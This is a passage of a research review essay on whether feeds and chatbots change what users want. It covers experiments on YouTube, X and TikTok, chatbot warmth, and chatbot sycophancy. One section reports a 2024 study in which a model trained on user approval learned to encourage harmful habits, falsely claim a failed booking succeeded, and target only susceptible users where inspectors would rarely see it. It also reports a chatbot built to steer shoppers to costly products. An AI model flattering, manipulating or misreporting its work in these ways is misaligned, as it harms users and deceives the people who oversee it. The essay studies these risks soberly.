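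The questions were sensitive enough to detect persuasion, since among moderates with the slanted system, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. But the slanted system changed what people saw by only 6 to 12 percentage points. With four chosen videos per person, that is about a quarter to half of a video, so it would be surprising if it changed many minds about gun control.

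The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment, in which 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect, but the side the videos took again affected moderates' opinions. Nearly 90% of participants said they had learned something, so where opinions changed, beliefs may well have changed too.

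### Fewer hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues made a larger change, targeting hostile political posts on X. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, and a language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added them for others, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

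People who saw 91% fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, while those who saw 23% more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and their margins of error nearly reach zero. The researchers say that shifts of this size match about three years of change in American attitudes, but this comparison doesn't show how long the shifts last.

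The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the warmth lasted through a month of normal use. People also felt less angry and less sad while reading the calmer feed, but the emotions they reported in the final survey did not differ detectably. Some of the warmth may also have come from their mood. Still, the experiment is good evidence that which posts people see can affect how they feel about their opponents. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

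### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the algorithm X used in the summer of 2023. Users could then choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for seven weeks.

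People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm used X more and became more conservative on current issues. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalties and feelings towards the two parties did not change. In its summary of the research, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities.

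Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. On the combined measure of political attitudes, people who moved to the chronological feed differed from those who kept the algorithm by only 0.02 standard deviations. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04, so the experiment would very probably have detected an opposite effect as large as the 0.12 shift.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, whose posts made up 11% of the algorithmic feed and 27% of the chronological one. Of the people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Posts from followed accounts still appear when the algorithm is off. The lasting change is therefore in the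 list of accounts a user follows and need not be in her mind, much as the light bulbs stayed in a house after the energy letters stopped.

The claim that the algorithm's influence persists comes from comparing two groups, people who had been using the chronological feed and people who had been using the algorithm. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again during the experiment. Those on the chronological feed were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the gap, but people who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently to an algorithm. The explanation is broadly convincing, but switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people would test it more directly.

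During the 2020 American election, an earlier experiment replaced the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes another experiment, which cut the number of posts from politically like-minded sources. Participants saw less uncivil content but did not become less polarised. Both experiments took something away from people who already used these sites. If an algorithm has most of its influence early on, removing it later could have no effect even though introducing it did.

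### Users who know that the algorithm is learning

People also change their behaviour to influence what an algorithm shows them, as Cen and colleagues found with their music player. This makes changes in taste hard to infer from a log of what people watch or play. Suppose someone who loves cooking videos usually watches half of those she sees. When they start to crowd out other videos, she skips more of them and watches only a quarter. The algorithm then shows her fewer, so she goes back to watching half. Someone reading the log could conclude that her taste faded and recovered, but she liked the videos equally throughout.

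Users' attempts to steer an algorithm can also distort an experiment if the groups differ in what they think the algorithm is learning. Participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment knew which feed they were using. Someone who had just moved to X's algorithmic feed might have followed a few accounts partly to teach it what she wanted, so the accounts she followed are an imperfect guide to her tastes. Survey answers about Ukraine are much less affected because they don't influence what X shows her next.

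### Algorithms that have too little time to adapt

Experiments on recommenders usually involve a small share of users for a few weeks, while the rest of the site carries on as before. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, explain why this can give the wrong answer. If a share $s$ of users gets a new recommender, the error is

$$\text{Bias}(s) = \tau_{\text{exp}}(s) - \tau^{*}$$

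where $\tau_{\text{exp}}(s)$ is the effect that the experiment measures and $\tau^{*}$ is the effect of giving the new recommender to everybody and letting the site settle down.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a social network chooses 1% of its users to test a ranking rule that favours calm political posts. These users see slightly calmer feeds and feel 0.2 degrees warmer towards the other party, but writers have no reason to change their style for 1% of the audience. If the rule applied to everyone, angry posts would lose most of their readers, writers would produce fewer of them, and the effect might be 2 degrees. The bias would then be 0.2 − 2 = −1.8 degrees, so the experiment would miss nine-tenths of the effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the Facebook and Instagram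 experiment, which could not measure how ranking algorithms change what people write.

Zheng and Zhao, who work for the games platform Roblox, give two examples. A new thumbnail design had no significant effect in tests but a positive one after launch, perhaps because creators redesigned their images to suit it. Changes to a ranking algorithm also did better after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao give no figures for either, so the examples illustrate the problem but don't show how large it usually is.

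The problem takes a different form in each experiment. The imitation of YouTube drew its recommendations from a list fixed in advance, so it could not learn from its users. The extension that reordered X feeds worked on posts supplied by X's own algorithm, which had only a week to respond to the change. In the sleep campaign, the app may have used data from treated users to improve everyone's recommendations. If so, the comparison group also received some of the effect, and the true effect is larger than the measured one.

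### What the null results rule out

The YouTube experiments make it unlikely that a single evening of slanted recommendations greatly changes the average viewer's opinions. Among conservatives in the gun control experiment, for example, the largest effect consistent with the data was 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, roughly equivalent to 16% of them moving one step on every five-point question.

An average can still hide a large effect on a few people. If slanted recommendations moved one viewer in a hundred by 0.5, half the length of the scale, the average would move by 0.005, a quarter of the smallest shift the experiments could reliably detect. On a site with two billion users, one in a hundred is 20 million people. Liu and colleagues looked for especially susceptible groups by age, education, political interest and YouTube use. They found none, but they acknowledge that their samples were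 too small to find a rare one.

Small effects might also add up. Suppose one session a week shifts a viewer's opinion by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to detect. If every shift were permanent, a year would move her by 0.52, more than half of the scale. If half of the accumulated shift faded each week, the total would never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02. The two cases would look the same after a single session.

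Which case is closer to the truth depends on how fast the effects fade, which none of the three opinion experiments measured. Liu and colleagues surveyed people immediately after the last video, Piccardi and colleagues a day after the feeds returned to normal, and Gauthier and colleagues while people were still on the assigned feed. Asking the same questions again a month or two later would have added little to the cost of any of these experiments.

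## Do chatbots change what their users want?

A chatbot writes each reply instead of picking it from a catalogue, but developers tune it with much the same signal that tunes a feed. In the usual method, described in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), people judge a model's answers, the developer trains a second model (a preference model) to predict those judgements, and the chatbot learns to write answers that this second model scores highly. Developers now also train on written principles and synthetic examples, but human feedback is still central. The system reward is therefore largely approval, usually of a single answer or conversation.

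Users get two kinds of reward from a chatbot, help and warmth. Someone who asks how to rescue a split sauce gets instructions, which makes the exchange a trade. She may also get a compliment on her cooking and a friendly question about who is coming to dinner. The warmth doesn't improve the instructions, but she may enjoy it and return to the chatbot for more of it.

Each reply from a chatbot also shapes the user's next request. If it asks a user about her guests, she might mention that she has fallen out with her sister, and the next exchange is about the sister. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) suggests that this could make a chatbot's feedback loop tighter than a social media feed's. A feed learns from users' choices among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can ask a question and write something new to suit the answer. If it has a memory,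 it can also use what it learned in the next conversation. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, without new data. Testing it would require randomly assigning people to different chatbots and following them for weeks.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial of this kind. The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, which it did by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, confiding in the user and showing an interest in the user's life.

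Written instructions can make a model behave this way, but users can talk it out of them. The researchers changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. From thousands of paired warm and cold replies, they computed a direction in these numbers, called a steering vector, that makes warm replies more likely. They then added a multiple of it during every conversation:

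$$A' = A + \lambda v$$

$A$ is the model's normal activity at one layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, and the doses were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Positive doses make the model warmer, negative doses make it colder, and zero leaves it unchanged. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with the dose and the replies stayed coherent.

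For the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and gave half a model that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-conversation study, so comparisons between the two are less reliable.

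In the table, "warm" covers the two positive doses and "cold" the two negative ones. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, could be chance | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell, and fell faster with warmer models |
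| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose, and rose faster with warmer models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Ratings of how engaging the warm models were fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19. About half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from people's growing tolerance of the cold models. Memory made little difference to most results.

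Engagement and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models and estimated that the median one released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at a dose of 0.28, so an ordinary chatbot is already on the warm side of the range. Making it slightly warmer would probably have a smaller effect than the table shows, because the comparison in the table is with unusually cold models.

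Warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones did, though the benefit faded over the month. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing. At the end, users of warm and cold models differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05, and by 0.04 in social health, which could be chance. People who discussed their emotional lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

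### Did wanting come apart from liking?

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler can want to play more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting diverged in a similar way with the warm models, because people found them less engaging over time but felt sadder when the conversations ended.

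On average, wanting rose and liking fell, but the rise in wanting is less certain. Participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were "finished this week", and most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when the conversations ended for good. Someone may be sadder about a final parting than about a weekend's break without wanting the chatbot any more than before. The steeper rise with warm models is uncertain for the same reason, since a more pleasant companion is sadder to lose.

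The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants choose, at the end, between leaving at once and spending extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice as high as those of people who had only a single conversation, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-conversation group said goodbye. But on average, people with warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, so politeness or curiosity may explain many of the goodbyes.

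Intentions to seek AI companionship are better evidence of a change in what people want. Everyone answered the same question before and after the month, and warm models were assigned at random. But 5.8 points is a modest difference, and the answers are forecasts. Participants may have learned that chatbots are better company than they had thought, which would change $P$ and not $U$.

People in the month-long trial answered in their last session, while people who had a single conversation answered a month later and showed no significant effect of warmth. Changing people's intentions may take repeated conversations, or the effect may fade within a month however many conversations people have. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right, because its last measurements came from the final session.

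Kirk and colleagues also report that 23.0% of all participants, including those with cold models, showed "signals of dependency formation", meaning that their liking fell while their sadness rose. Warm models added about one such person for every 23 users. Warm models combined with emotional topics added one for every 11, compared with cold models and political topics. The classification counts any rise or fall, however small, and uses the same question about sadness. It describes a pattern in the ratings and does not diagnose addiction.

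### Flattery, judgement and reliance

The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users or flatter them. On standard tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found a similar link, and the effect of warmth training was larger when users stated a belief (11.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6). Some of the apparent effect of warmth in the month-long trial could therefore be due to flattery.

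*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on flattery by chatbots. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third, for a total of 2,405 participants. In the most realistic of the three, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

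People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In the other experiments, participants imagined a conflict, read a reply and wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. The effect on judgement was about the same whether the researchers said the reply came from a person or an AI.

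The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the other chatbot told people they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The participants also answered immediately after a single exposure. Someone who becomes surer that she was right in a quarrel has changed her belief about it, but may still value the friendship as much as before.

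In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. Each week they rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. On a 7-point scale, the preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller among people with the flattering chatbot than among those with the neutral one.

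The two groups were comparing their friends with different chatbots, so the apparent preference shift may only reflect which chatbot each group used. A person whose tastes never changed would still rate a more pleasant chatbot higher. The difference also appeared early and persisted, as it would if people were judging two different products. A better test would give both groups the same chatbot at the end and ask them again.

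Ratings of satisfaction with real social life avoid this problem, since everyone was judging their own friends and family. They averaged 5.51 out of 7 with the flattering chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one, though people spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that a chatbot's effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their relationships. That would be an important change, but the difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure. The flattering chatbot also had no detectable effect on how understood people felt by others, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

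People may like flattery from the start. In another of these experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Automated audits may also count courtesy as flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used a language model to rewrite human comments to sound more open to the other person's view. The verdict, such as "you're in the wrong", stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic. The experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers controlled whether the chatbot agreed with the user.

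Decisions with money at stake could provide firmer evidence than ratings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on finance, health and public policy in the US, UK and India. Participants made decisions with real stakes, and the experiments measured changes in their beliefs and behaviour. As with the investing apps, though, only a later test away from the chatbot could show that participants' taste for risk had changed.

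### Values and judgement in real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the topics and chatbots. To study ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, displace her moral judgements or lead her to act against her values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked who was right in a relationship and accepted the chatbot's verdict that their partner was "toxic" or "manipulative".

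Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for displaced value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

These rates measure the risk of harm, but the researchers also looked for signs that it had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, such as users acting on a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. They found no cases of displaced value judgements.

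That last result is weak evidence about whether users' values changed, because the method depended on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. A user whose values had changed would probably be content with her new judgements and have no regrets to report.

The rates also depend on machine classification. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". Even a small error rate matters because severe cases are so rare. A rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe, it would produce about 500 false alarms, nearly half of the total. The classifier could also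 miss real cases, and in a test the first filter discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

### What training on approval can teach a chatbot

The worry that training on user approval could make a chatbot exploit people predates these studies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to provide it. In another, it learned to say it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed.

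The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the first setting susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged only them. In a group of 1,000 users, it would please the 20 susceptible ones without annoying the other 980. An inspector who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the 20. Users in this setting gave feedback after a single reply, so the chatbot did not need a long horizon to learn this behaviour.

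Another language model simulated the users, and the researchers included hints of gullibility in the descriptions of the susceptible ones. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often training on real users' feedback does.

Sharma and colleagues later found some evidence from real users, in more than 500,000 conversations that the users had rated. Users gave a larger share of thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. They gave a smaller share than average when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it.

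But companies don't usually train on raw thumbs up alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite bad responses, such as requests for a moral verdict, generated 32 answers to each and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. This selection barely changed the share of harmful answers. That is more reassuring than the 2024 result, although the preference model did little to prevent harmful answers. Picking the best of 32 answers is a weaker test than repeated retraining, which gives a model many chances to develop new tactics.

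### Why chat logs can't settle the cause

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. New Claude models came out during that time, but Sharma and colleagues could not say whether the models caused the rise. Users may have grown more comfortable discussing their problems, or a more vulnerable group of people may have started giving ratings.

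The same difficulty arises with a single user. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot more each month and sees her friends less. Li and colleagues point out that the chatbot may be isolating her more, she may be turning to it because she is already isolated, or both may be true. The chat log would also leave out a recent move or the end of a relationship.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that in some cases even an endless record of choices would not be enough. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options, such as asking a chatbot or a friend for advice. Source $k$ gives good advice with probability $\mu_k$. The user recognises good advice as good with probability $u$ and mistakes bad advice for good with probability $v$. The advice therefore seems good to her with probability

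$$\nu_k = u\,\mu_k + v\,(1-\mu_k)$$

Suppose the chatbot is right 50% of the time and the friend 70%. The user always recognises good advice ($u = 1$) but also accepts 60% of bad advice ($v = 0.6$). The chatbot then seems right 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 80% of the time, and the friend 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 88%. An unbiased user whose chatbot and friend really were right 80% and 88% of the time would learn from the same impressions and make choices with the same probabilities, so nobody could tell the two users apart from their choices alone.

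The proof assumes that the bias is the same for every source. But the argument also works if flattery makes only the chatbot's advice seem better than it is, because the user's choices depend only on how good each source seems. The chatbot would then seem right 80% of the time and the friend 70%, and the user would come to prefer the chatbot, just as an unbiased user would if the chatbot really were right 80% of the time.

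Real chat logs contain words as well as choices, so they hold more evidence than this model allows. A user may explain why she came back, or mention that a friend disagreed. But she may also repeat explanations the chatbot gave her, and she could be wrong about why she returned.

Biechy and colleagues show that intervening can help reveal a bias that grows with the user's confidence, as confirmation bias does. The observer makes a favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a sufficiently biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. This test doesn't work for every fixed bias, and they don't settle whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

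A company could hardly give people bad marriage advice as an experiment, but it could safely vary a chatbot's warmth at random, as Kirk and colleagues did, and then move everyone to the same plain chatbot for a month. Suppose the people who had used the warm version still sought more AI companionship at the end. The current chatbot's manner couldn't explain the difference, because everyone would be using the same one, and neither could the kind of people who used the warm version, because they were assigned to it at random. The researchers would still have to ask how much each group expected to enjoy that companionship, to tell whether people's tastes had changed or they had learned something.

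## Are users better or worse off?

Software can leave a user better or worse off whether or not it changes her preferences. The effect is easier to judge when her preferences stay the same, because we can use them to evaluate her life both with and without the software.

### When preferences stay the same

The simplest way to test whether a system leaves users better off is to take it away. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivation raised their reported well-being. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Someone who follows politics closely might accept slightly lower well-being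 in return for the news, so the result doesn't settle whether Facebook is worth having.

After the experiment, these people used Facebook much less and valued it less in money terms. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measure of a site's value, the amount users would want for giving it up, may be too high. People may have learned that they missed Facebook less than they expected, or a habit may have faded. If they learned something, the later valuation is probably the better guide to Facebook's value to them.

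Another weakness of money values is that they usually measure what a site is worth to one person while everyone she knows keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to value a four-week break from TikTok or Instagram under three conditions. The answers could lead to real payments, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

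| Condition | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| She deactivates alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| She deactivates after the researchers have asked the other participants at her university to do so | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at her university deactivate, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would have to be paid $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 for everyone on campus, herself included, to quit. These answers are consistent. If she values a campus without TikTok at $0, she values using it along with everyone else at −$24 and being the only one to quit at −$24 − $55 = −$79. She keeps using TikTok because quitting alone would be worse. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and it requires neither a change in taste nor a lack of self-control.

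A user will keep using an app as long as she prefers it to leaving. The developer can maintain that preference by improving the app or by making absence more unpleasant, for example with a message saying that her friends are discussing a video she hasn't seen. Both could raise engagement, but only improving the app makes her better off.

The researchers repeated the test with map apps to check whether students just disliked technology companies. Students placed a clearly positive value on the existence of map apps. Among users who would rather see the platform gone, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, according to a later summary by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), *Product market traps in social media*.

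The trap appears to be real for many students, but its size is uncertain. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to take a break may like these apps less than others do. The result also depends on the question asked. About 60% of TikTok users would rather have everyone deactivate for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok, perhaps because a month off at one university is more appealing than losing the app for good.

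### What people click on and what they say they want

A feed that maximises engagement could serve users badly even if their tastes stay fixed, because the posts they react to may differ from the ones they would choose on reflection. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. They then showed each person both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see more like it.

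Twitter's algorithm showed users more emotional tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side than the chronological feed did, and the political tweets it picked made users feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer those political tweets to the ones in the chronological feed. Yet in Twitter's own earlier randomised experiments, people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. For political content at least, time spent seems to be a poor measure of what users say they want.

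The researchers also assembled a third feed from the tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's existing views. Nobody used this feed over time, so the study can't show whether people would have been happier with it after a month. Companies may have some commercial reason to try such a feed. The paper cites a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. But survey answers are harder to predict than clicks because they are much scarcer.

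Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the users' broader values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. They asked users about their values and had a language model label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated slightly negatively with users' own (−0.15).

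Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, and few of the reactions were replies. A mismatch also doesn't prove that users are worse off, because someone who values kindness may still want to know what her opponents are saying.

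### Can users recognise a better algorithm?

A choice of algorithms might protect users if they could tell a good ranking from a bad one. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with 284 people who chose among lotteries paying $10, $5 or nothing. Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk as a fixed standard for judging their later choices. People then chose from ranked lists, ten times with each of two algorithms. One algorithm ranked lotteries by the person's expected utility. The other, the platform algorithm, gave equal weight to that utility and to keeping the expected payout low.

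Suppose someone values $m$ dollars at $\sqrt{m}$. To her, a certain $5 is about as good as a lottery with a 50% chance of $10, a 29% chance of $5 and a 21% chance of nothing. The lottery pays $6.45 on average, so the platform algorithm puts the certain $5 first. She is no worse off than with the lottery, and the platform saves an average of $1.45. But the same algorithm will put an option that is slightly worse for her above a better one if doing so saves the platform enough.

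With the platform algorithm, people chose lotteries worth $0.70 less per round on average, or $0.57 less after adjusting for their own attitudes to risk. Each person then received $1 and could spend some of it to raise their odds of getting one of the algorithms for ten more rounds. On average, they spent a net $0.14 in favour of the better algorithm.

An earlier 2026 version of *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* reported that people would pay only $0.15 more for each extra dollar they gained from the better algorithm and concluded that people seemed to underestimate its benefits. In the current version, the figure is about $0.08 and could be due to chance.

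Neither figure is good evidence that people undervalue better recommendations, because even someone who fully understood the benefit of the better algorithm would have done best to spend nothing. Spending the whole dollar raised the chance of getting the preferred algorithm from 50% to 100%, and at most one of the ten rounds would count for payment. Spending it made sense only if the better algorithm was worth over $2 more per round, and for every participant the gap between the two algorithms' top recommendations was smaller than that.

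In the earlier version's sample, 88 of the 298 people spent money to raise their chance of getting the platform algorithm. Some may have found its lists easier to use, but many had probably failed to notice which algorithm was better for them, even though they could see the lotteries' odds. Real products are harder to compare, so letting users choose an algorithm would probably help some and lead others to pick a worse one.

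In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) randomly assigned people to shop with ordinary search, GPT, Gemini or a version of GPT designed to steer them towards expensive products. The chatbots raised spending, and the steering version raised it most. Differences in perceived quality did not explain the increase. Shoppers who pay more for products they don't consider better are worse off by their own standards, whether or not their tastes have changed.

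### When the standard changes too

Every comparison so far uses one set of preferences to score the user's situation. That doesn't work for someone like Bob, whose preferences from before he became a conspiracy theorist conflict with those he has now. Suppose the operator of an app can give a user a compulsive feed, a useful service or nothing for the next ten months. The earlier self is the user as she is now, and the later self is the person she would become after one month of the feed. The scores are invented, and each covers one month.

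| | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive feed | −4 | +6 |
| Useful service | +2 | +1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The useful service is best and the feed is worse than nothing by her earlier self's scores, but the feed is best by her later self's scores. Scoring each month by her preferences at the time gives the feed −4 in the first month and +6 in each of the next nine, for a total of 50. If the useful service doesn't change her preferences, it gets 2 a month, for a total of 20, so the feed is again better. A shorter period reverses this result, as in Bob's case. Over two months, the feed totals 2 and the useful service totals 4.

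The later self's +6 may also be misleading. If it is inferred from how often she opens the app, it may measure how much she wants to use the app rather than how much she likes using it.

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing between selves. They call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if every set of preferences $\theta$ that the user could come to have rates it at least as highly as no action by the system:

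$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ evaluated under $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. The feed fails because the earlier self rates it below 0, while the useful service passes because both selves rate it above 0. Applying the rule only requires checking whether each self prefers the policy to doing nothing, not weighing one self's −4 against another's +6.

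This rule is the basis of one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The last column of the table shows how each objective applies to the example, assuming that the user's preferences would not change without the feed.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main failure | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Rewards changing her if the later gains are large enough | Feed |
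| Final reward | Those she ends up with, applied to the whole period | Ignores every objection she had before she changed | Feed |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | Can lock in preferences she would have outgrown | Useful service |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve beyond that, and can still change her | Useful service |
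| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave little to do except nothing | Useful service |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, for the next step only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable | Useful service |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system can still lead her away from it | Depends on the set |
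| ParetoUD | All of them | May allow only doing nothing | Useful service |

ParetoUD chooses among the unambiguously desirable policies. It picks one for which no other policy in that group would make one self better off without making another worse off. Its weakness is that any possible self can veto a policy. If the later self rated the useful service at −1 instead of +1, the rule would allow only doing nothing, even though the user as she is now would benefit from the service and might never become that later self.

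The rule can also be too permissive because it compares totals. If the operator can mix the options over the ten months, seven months of the useful service and three of the feed give the earlier self 7 × 2 − 3 × 4 = +2 and the later self 7 × 1 + 3 × 6 = +25, so the mixture passes. It is also Pareto efficient, since any mixture with less of the feed would give the later self less. An operator could therefore get a few months of a harmful service past the rule by combining them with a good one. Applying the rule to each month separately would prevent this, but it would also forbid any service that is unpleasant at first and valuable later.

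### A poet who hates poetry

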